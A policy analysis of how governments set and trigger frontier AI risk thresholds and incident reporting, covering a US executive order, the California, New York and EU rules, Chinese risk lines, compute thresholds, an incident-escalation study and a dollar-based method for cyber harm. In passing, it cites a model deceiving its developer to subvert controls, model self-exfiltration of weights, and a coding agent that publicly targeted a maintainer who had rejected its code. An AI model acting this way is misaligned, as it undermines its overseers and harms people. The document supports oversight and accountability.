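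Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws use a 10^26 threshold. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the December 2026 inventory should list it with that start date, not as an active trigger. Both state laws and the EU's systemic-risk duties can apply to models with downloadable weights.

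### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The US order reverses this arrangement. The government sets the capability level, and no developer has to take part. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might submit a model and never learn its score.

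The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the determination is the general threshold or the verdict on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside can catch errors when one official both sets and applies the standard. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

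Under the voluntary framework, developers can then ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. If partners are due to receive a model on October 1 and the public on November 1, the government's 30-day window opens on September 1 at the earliest. The agencies have no deadline for replying. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that developers can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the standard is undefined.

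The end of Section 3 bars using the section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for any model, including frontier models. A developer that declines to take part therefore does not violate the order. A developer that feels badly treated cannot sue the government under the order, because a later clause excludes any enforceable right against the government.

Designation has another use, in a different section of the order. That section directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Crossing a developer's threshold mostly leads to restrictions, while crossing the government's can lead to both closer inspection and wider use by defenders. The two responses may therefore conflict even when the developer and the government agree about what the model can do.

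How often the trigger applies depends on whether it is based on a model's capability level or its improvement over earlier models. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". But the order describes a fixed threshold. If one model scores well above that threshold and its successor scores slightly higher, the order as worded would cover the successor, but Sacks's standard would not.

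### The confidential framework of August 2026

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time. It did not publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through the document the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. On September 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

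Outsiders know about the contents mainly from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, that a covered frontier model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release versions, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

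If these accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the order's. The order covers only cyber capabilities, while the framework's "national security risks" could in principle include help with biological weapons. But the framework excludes open models, which the order does not. An inventory should record both versions and mark the framework's as reported. Even the companies seem unsure how to apply it. One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean".

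The scheme excludes open-weight models, but officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to cover them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. An extension would do little about Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because the scheme relies on the voluntary cooperation of American companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, made this point and described restrictions on using Chinese models as a separate fight over access and procurement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could even help Chinese open-source companies. American open-source companies get the same exemption, though, so any advantage would be over closed models.

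It is also hard to tell how much the government uses the process. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not confirm that any developer had provided one before release, according to ExecutiveGov. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had submitted Astra and found the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So at least one model that reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold also went through the federal review. Whether the NSA designated Astra as covered is unclear, because neither the government nor the company has to publish a result or even disclose that a review took place.

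### What supporters and critics say

Supporters mostly value how little the order demands of companies. Sacks called shortening the review from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 a "game changer", because companies can run it alongside other release preparations. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the voluntary and phased approach. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the attempt to avoid mandatory licensing but warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons. By September, the center had co-signed a letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 26 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asking the president to publish the framework. The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but objected that sharing the rest only with the largest companies puts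 smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Semafor's columnist, who defends some of the secrecy, also thinks there is less to hide than critics fear, because most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector and the government is still learning, as aviation regulators were in the 1920s. That may be true of the tests, but it doesn't explain why a company has to rely on its memory of a meeting for the definition of a covered model.

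Another criticism is that participation isn't really voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models ten days after the president signed the order, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit a launch at the government's request. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the government's power came from export control law, not the order. The inventory should therefore keep the order marked as voluntary and list export controls in a separate row as binding, with no published capability level.

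The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses that would remain even if nobody felt pressured. Major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Participation also concentrates sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in federal systems, which makes those systems more attractive to attackers.

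A second voluntary scheme followed on September 29, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They promised internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, a team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page document, which covers biology, unlike the order. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord lacks a common test method. Its deadlines are also calendar dates that don't depend on a model's abilities. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories agreed in December to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards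 for their controls by January 31, 2027. The Accord therefore belongs in the inventory as a source of outside checks on thresholds, but it has no trigger of its own.

### The UK and China

The UK has relied on cooperation with developers instead of a statutory trigger. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements, sometimes before release. The institute publishes findings about capabilities, but the UK has published no score at which a minister must act or a developer must wait. The findings can still be good evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold set by someone else.

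Its access to American models may also depend on the confidential US framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In August, it was also unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. If it cannot, British testers might have to wait until American partners have a model, or longer.

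China's best-known thresholds of this kind come from a research document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework sets yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators, and red lines, which mark levels of risk it defines as intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

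A technical report that accompanied the framework applied the lines to models of the time. None crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. These results are far too old to describe the models of December 2026, but they show that models can be assessed against the lines, though the result may be uncertain. The yellow zone resembles the buffer that some Western developers leave below their thresholds, but the response to entering it is public.

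The framework does not bind Chinese developers. They are subject to rules, in force since 2023, that require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That trigger depends on who can use a service and what it might lead them to think or do, so it may not apply to a model that could help design a weapon but has no public users.

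### How well compute still works

The figure of 10^26 operations has outlasted the federal order that introduced it, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. Lawmakers liked the figure because a developer can calculate its compute before training starts, and because large amounts of compute require expensive hardware that is hard to hide. Both reasons still hold, but neither applies to a classified cyber benchmark, since a developer cannot predict the result of a test it is not allowed to see.

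Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Whether this puts them below the state laws' compute threshold depends on what each count includes. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model could exceed the threshold even if its pretraining alone did not. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified on the social network X that its figure includes post-training. Since both counts include post-training, most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

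A hypothetical model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10^25, just under the line. Another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model, which wouldn't happen under a law that counted only pretraining. The EU's count is broader in one respect, because the Act's preamble also mentions generating synthetic data, which California's definition doesn't. In Europe, a developer that uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one may therefore have to add that computing to the smaller model's total.

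The disclosure does not show that every important model falls below the line. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, the line still covers Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, because one sufficiently large model is enough. But the duties attached to individual models do not apply below the line, so Anthropic can release a model there without the report that California requires for a frontier model. The company says some of its models below the line pushed the frontier of capabilities.

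The EU's lower threshold gives more protection, though perhaps not for long. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become 3 times as efficient. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely above the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models or amend the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

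backslashN worries about a wider consequence. Some proposals for international agreements assume that governments can safely leave small computing clusters unmonitored, and that assumption weakens if small clusters can train dangerous models. De Mooy, like the Frontier Model Forum, would keep compute only as a screen, and would add tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for material changes after training, and authority to update the criteria. This seems right for the two existing lines, which are still useful for finding large developers early.

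### Which developer thresholds have a government counterpart

A developer threshold has a weak government counterpart if a law requires the developer to consider the same harm but lets it choose the level, and a strong one if a government sets its own level. Only cyber thresholds have a strong counterpart, and that level is classified, voluntary and reportedly limited to closed models.

Government triggers cover automated AI research least, even though all three leading developers have thresholds for it. California's summaries of internal risk and the EU's duties on loss of control come closest, but neither sets a rate of progress at which a government must respond. In the table, "EU" means the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. New York's law should add a second state to the California entries in January.

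| Developer threshold | Nearest binding rule | Nearest voluntary scheme | Does a government set the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: Anthropic CB-1, OpenAI High, Google DeepMind level 1 | EU; California | EU Code tiers; Chinese lines; UK tests | No |
| Novel weapons: Anthropic CB-2, OpenAI Critical | EU; California, with no separate level | As above | No |
| Cyberattacks that people direct: OpenAI High, Google DeepMind level 1 | EU; California's definition may not fit | Order 14409; EU Code tiers; Chinese lines; UK tests | Yes, but classified |
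| Cyberattacks without human intervention: OpenAI Critical | EU; California | As above | Yes, but classified; not known whether it separates this level from the one above |
| Automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None directly; California's internal-risk summaries and EU duties on loss of control come closest | Chinese lines | No |
| Evading human oversight: Google DeepMind's tracked level | EU; California | EU Code tiers; Chinese lines | No |
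| Harmful manipulation: OpenAI's compliance tier, Google DeepMind | EU | EU Code tiers; Chinese lines | No |

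## Checking which incidents reach a government

Governments can also learn about a dangerous model when something goes wrong with it. The EU and California already require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. These reports could reveal dangers that the compute and capability triggers miss. But the laws define most reportable incidents by the resulting harm, so a developer may not have to report an alarming discovery if no harm has resulted.

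### Definitions and deadlines

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Developers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, which are listed in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute's *Article 73* page sets out a separate duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on use. The rules for those systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

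California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature copied them almost word for word when it rewrote the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
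| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, plus an entry for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | As above | Infrastructure 2 days, breach 5, death 10, other harms 15 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same four harms | National market surveillance authorities | Infrastructure or widespread infringement 2 days, death 10, other harms 15 |
| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control causing death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
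| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California |

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this to mean that the incident must definitely have happened. New York also counts from the moment the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident happened. Suppose a developer has good reason on May 1 to think that a model out of its control caused a death, and confirms it on May 20. The developer would have to report to New York by May 4 and, under the Code, to the EU by May 11. On Route Fifty's reading, it could wait until June 4 to report to California.

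### A stolen model under each rule

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its most capable model. The developer already treats this model as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and whoever holds the weights can train away its refusals. Nobody knows who took them, and there are no known injuries.

In California the developer doesn't have to report the theft. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and this theft doesn't fit any of the other three kinds. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, even though a stolen model of this sort could well put lives in imminent danger, because the rule covers only critical safety incidents that pose such a danger. If the thief then uses the model to empty bank accounts, the developer still has nothing to report unless the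 model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident costs more than $1 billion.

New York's shorter deadline makes no difference, because the state uses the same definition. A developer there must report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so believing that a theft will probably lead to deaths isn't enough to require a report.

The answer under the EU Code seems to be the opposite. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", and does not mention injury. However, under its glossary, the EU AI Act's definition prevails for any term the Act defines, including "serious incident". A developer's lawyer could therefore argue that a theft without harm is not yet a serious incident. *Recital 115* of the Act gives this argument some support, because it treats model theft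 as a matter of cybersecurity, separate from incident reporting. A regulator could reply that signatories agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose, and that listing theft would add little if someone had to be hurt first. The regulator's reading seems better to me only because it gives the entry on theft a practical effect, and a developer that did not report a theft would still have an arguable defence.

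California also treats the loss of a model's weights differently depending on how they were taken. If the model copied itself out by deceiving its developer, the incident could be reportable even if no one was injured, but theft by a person is reportable only if it leads to injury. The state requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, yet they don't have to report a failure of that protection if it injures no one.

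### Where a report goes

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers. It may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The public cannot get the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. New York's arrangement is similar, with the first summary due in 2028. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the California reports will have. A federal biosecurity official might therefore never hear about an incident that a developer reported correctly and on time.

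Both state laws cover only models above the compute threshold. California encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. Some Claude models appear to fall below the threshold, so an incident involving one of them could go unreported even if someone died.

The EU's Code has more follow-up. A developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then sends a final version within 60 days.

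### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether escalation rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up their own rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, choosing eight criteria from 27 candidates in AI laws, incident databases and other industries' practice. An assessor works through them in order:

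1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of weights, or loss of the developer's control?
4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
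5. **Harm.** Has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and is it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is needed). An incident is escalated if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes harm of at least level 4 and spreads across borders. Informative near misses, and less severe incidents that matter to other countries, lead to an alert.

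The model theft would presumably qualify for escalation under the third criterion, even if it injured no one. But if the thief used ordinary hacking tools, AI didn't cause the theft, so an assessor who applied the first criterion strictly would discard the case before reaching the third. The order of the criteria needs an exception for model thefts.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

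| Incident | Risk type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Cyber | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors, with the chatbot Grok | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database of the AI-agent platform Moltbook in under three minutes, obtaining 1.5 million access tokens | Multi-agent | Alert |
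| Chatbot users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Loss of control | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI's role is unconfirmed | Weapons | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Military | Discard |
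| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities about a user's violent conversations before the user carried out a school shooting | Public safety | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated fake news | Manipulation | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of over 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Manipulation | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. Some of the decisions to discard an incident are more debatable. Any evidence that AI helped in the ricin case may be in a developer's chat logs, and nobody has a reason to look there once the case is discarded. The school shooting was discarded because AI didn't cause it, although local police would surely have wanted the warning.

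The results for the Grok images and for psychological harm also depend heavily on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated once they counted the individual harms together, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way of adding categories up. On a strict reading, then, neither should have escalated on severity.

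Ten incidents chosen to cover different types of risk can show how a rule fails, but not how often it does. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results, and suggest exercises in which several kinds of organisation work through the cases. They tested their own criteria rather than the laws, so their conclusions about EU and California law come mostly from comparing the legal texts with what the ten cases required.

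### Why the laws miss incidents

One cause is that most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, but not what that person does outside its systems. A hospital or police force may see the injuries without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues argue that incidents should be reported before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They identify California's clause on deceptive models as the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm, though the Code's entry for stolen weights may be another.

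The paper quotes California's theft clause as covering property damage as well as death and injury, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty does not cover property damage, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests.

The laws also judge incidents one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, according to the paper. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, but the researchers rated the millions of images together at level 4 or 5. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". If AI agents acting without oversight committed 40 unrelated frauds of $30 million each, the $1.2 billion total would exceed the state's threshold, but no single fraud would. The EU Code lets developers put several similar serious incidents in one report, which saves paperwork but doesn't help when each incident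 is too small to qualify as serious.

Judging cases one at a time also makes causation harder to establish. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on high-risk systems, treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. When hundreds of conversations preceded someone's breakdown, it may be impossible to determine whether the breakdown would have occurred without a particular one.

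Some legal tests are very hard to measure. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. "Serious harm" to health has no measurable cut-off either. California's figures for casualties and damage are much clearer, but they exclude many incidents, such as the paper's example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. These high figures apply only to catastrophic risks, and one injury is enough in cases of weight theft or loss of control.

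The remaining cause is that the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, while some harms are ongoing. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Requiring a report whenever such harm occurs would soon make the reports meaningless, but the government wouldn't learn about the harm if it never triggered one.

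The proposed solution comes from banking, where firms track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously and report unusual changes. With a hypothetical tolerance of 0.09%, for example, a rise from 0.07% (about 500,000 people) to 0.1% (about 700,000) would trigger a report. This would detect a model update that made things worse, but the original 500,000 cases would become the baseline, so someone still has to decide whether that level is acceptable.

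### Do definitions and data have to come first?

Gomez and colleagues trace all four causes to triggers' dependence on definitions of harm, which can be used only if someone has the necessary data. If developers cannot agree on what psychological harm is, nobody can score it, and a threshold for it will never take effect. They conclude that agreed definitions and data collection must come before better triggers, which are not enough on their own.

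This is convincing for continuing harms, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but are not the same, so adding their figures would be meaningless. It is much less convincing for stolen weights, because the developer has the data as soon as it discovers the theft, and the EU Code already defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. California could remove the words about death and injury from its theft clause without waiting for a new measure of harm.

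The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers include data on near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires near-miss reports, whereas international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame. The Moltbook case shows why near misses matter. The researchers who found the open database did little harm, but an attacker could have done a great deal. Developers may worry that reporting will count against them. The EU says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice.

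### Lessons from health, nuclear safety and finance

Under the International Health Regulations, countries must always notify the World Health Organization of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza that infect people. One case is enough, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) applies a similar idea to accidents that may send radioactive material across a border, so a government need not wait for anyone to fall ill. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this approach for their immediate-escalation criterion.

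A short list of events that always require notice would suit AI well, and theft of model weights is an obvious candidate. The list would need a capability condition, because the danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do, whereas smallpox is dangerous whichever laboratory it escapes from. Theft of the weights of a 2023 chatbot would hardly justify an international alert now. The condition might be that the developer had already treated the model as crossing one of its weapons or cyber thresholds. It would then have the same problems as those thresholds, including developers' freedom to reword them.

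The theft of a file is also harder to detect. Doctors in any country can diagnose a disease, and instruments in a neighbouring country can pick up radiation, but copying a file leaves no trace abroad. A government usually has to learn of the theft from the developer before it can warn anyone else.

Financial regulation offers a way to handle incidents that are individually small. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, its measures of seriousness include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, and costs above €100,000. These thresholds are far easier to apply than "serious harm" and much lower than California's.

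AI developers could use the same method for failures in their own products, where they can count affected users. It works less well when a group spreads its activity across several companies' models, because no single developer sees the whole pattern. Sharing anonymised data would help with that. But intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed them.

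## Translating cyber thresholds into one measure

Developers' cyber thresholds and California's law measure different things, so comparing them requires a common unit. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm in dollars per year. They apply the method most fully to cyberattacks, which happen often enough to leave records of attempts and losses.

### From wording to dollars

The method has five steps. The first is to classify each threshold by what it measures, which is capability for OpenAI and added harm for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold to convert, and Anterola and colleagues set aside OpenAI's Critical level because it has no counterpart.

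The second step is to list the ways in which harm can happen. The paper has ten "pathways", two for each of five tiers of attacker. For each pathway, the expected harm in a year is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. For password theft, the paper assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of harm each time, which comes to $80 billion.

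The third step is to separate the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds. In general form,

added harm = sum over pathways of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

AI could raise any of the three terms. For their published figures, Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts that AI brings about:

added harm = sum over pathways of (q × N × P × h)

Here q is the number of extra attempts as a fraction of the existing ones, and P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds. For password theft, the paper sets q at 0.20 and P at 0.12. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 1.92 million succeed, causing $19.2 billion in added harm. This shortcut ignores existing attackers who start using AI. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the general formula would give $35.2 billion.

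The fourth step is to choose an indicator, so that some values of P come from a test. A good indicator resembles the harm in question, has been validated by other evaluators, and leaves room for scores to rise. Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so the paper sets P at 0.60 for attacks on large companies.

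The table gives the results for a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can use.

| Attackers | Pathways | Harm without AI, per year | Harm that AI adds, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, low skill | Password theft, common malware | $120 billion | $26.40 billion |
| Tier 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
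| Tier 4 | Attacks on hardened organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Tier 5, government-level resources | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

### What the $67.9 billion depends on

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the inputs are their own assumptions. The main exception is the $500 billion total, which comes from a separate estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to that total. The large share for low-skill attacks therefore results from how they divided the total, and every dollar figure rises or falls with it.

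The first two tiers account for $49.65 billion of the added harm, and that amount doesn't depend on The Last Ones. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 attempts according to the paper, would add $55.9 billion. All three models are far above Google DeepMind's "severe scale" if that means $1 billion a year, but only Mythos Preview is above it if it means $60 billion. Google DeepMind's threshold gives no figure, so the method can't yet show whether it is stricter or looser than OpenAI's.

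The value of 0.60 for large companies is also doubtful, because The Last Ones has no defenders. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the estimated chances of success for each phase of such an attack, they got 0.084, about a seventh of that value. They report the discrepancy as an open question and keep the higher figure. With the lower figure, tier 3 would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

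Other omissions could make the total too high or too low. The method counts AI's help to attackers but not to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. The paper also bases its estimate of extra attempts on the number that people make today, and that estimate might be far too low if models could run attacks by themselves.

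Adding up the pathways also treats them as separate, although a password stolen in one can be used to launch ransomware in another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. These could represent the links between pathways and carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result. Anterola and colleagues give single figures and recommend both improvements for a later version.

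They compare the $67.9 billion total with the $1 billion damage figure in the California and New York laws. But the total covers a year, and the legal figure applies to a single incident. The 1.92 million password thefts in the example cost $10,000 each, so none of them comes close to the legal definition of a catastrophe. It would be wrong to say that such a model exceeds California's threshold 68 times over.

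### How release conditions change the result

The fifth step is to adjust for who can use the model and how. The analyst multiplies the added harm in each pathway by an exposure factor, s, which is 1 for public access.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
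| Vetted customers only | 0.001 for tier 1, rising to 0.09 for tier 5 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The estimate for public access stays above $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline, which gives $13.6 billion. To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The target would be about 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.74% with the highest.

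Anterola and colleagues split exposure into parts that an auditor could measure. Four of them are multiplied together: the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's capability they can use, how heavily they can use it, and the chance that monitoring misses them. Leakage, for example through stolen weights, is added to the result. In an invented example, 10% of attackers get in, keep the model's full capability, can use it half as much as they could with public access, and escape detection 20% of the time. That gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. With leakage of 0.2%, the developer meets the 1.5% target. With leakage of 1%, the developer exceeds it, and even perfect vetting would leave a margin of only 0.5 percentage points.

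Access for vetted customers seems to pass easily, at $0.32 billion, but no measurements support the exposure factors. The paper assumes that vetting cuts exposure to 0.9% for the criminals in tier 3. If the true figure were 5%, the total would be about $1.05 billion. So the 1.5% is useful as something for auditors to check, but it doesn't show that any existing access programme is good enough. Auditors would need to find out how often identity checks admit the wrong people, users get around refusals and someone hijacks an account.

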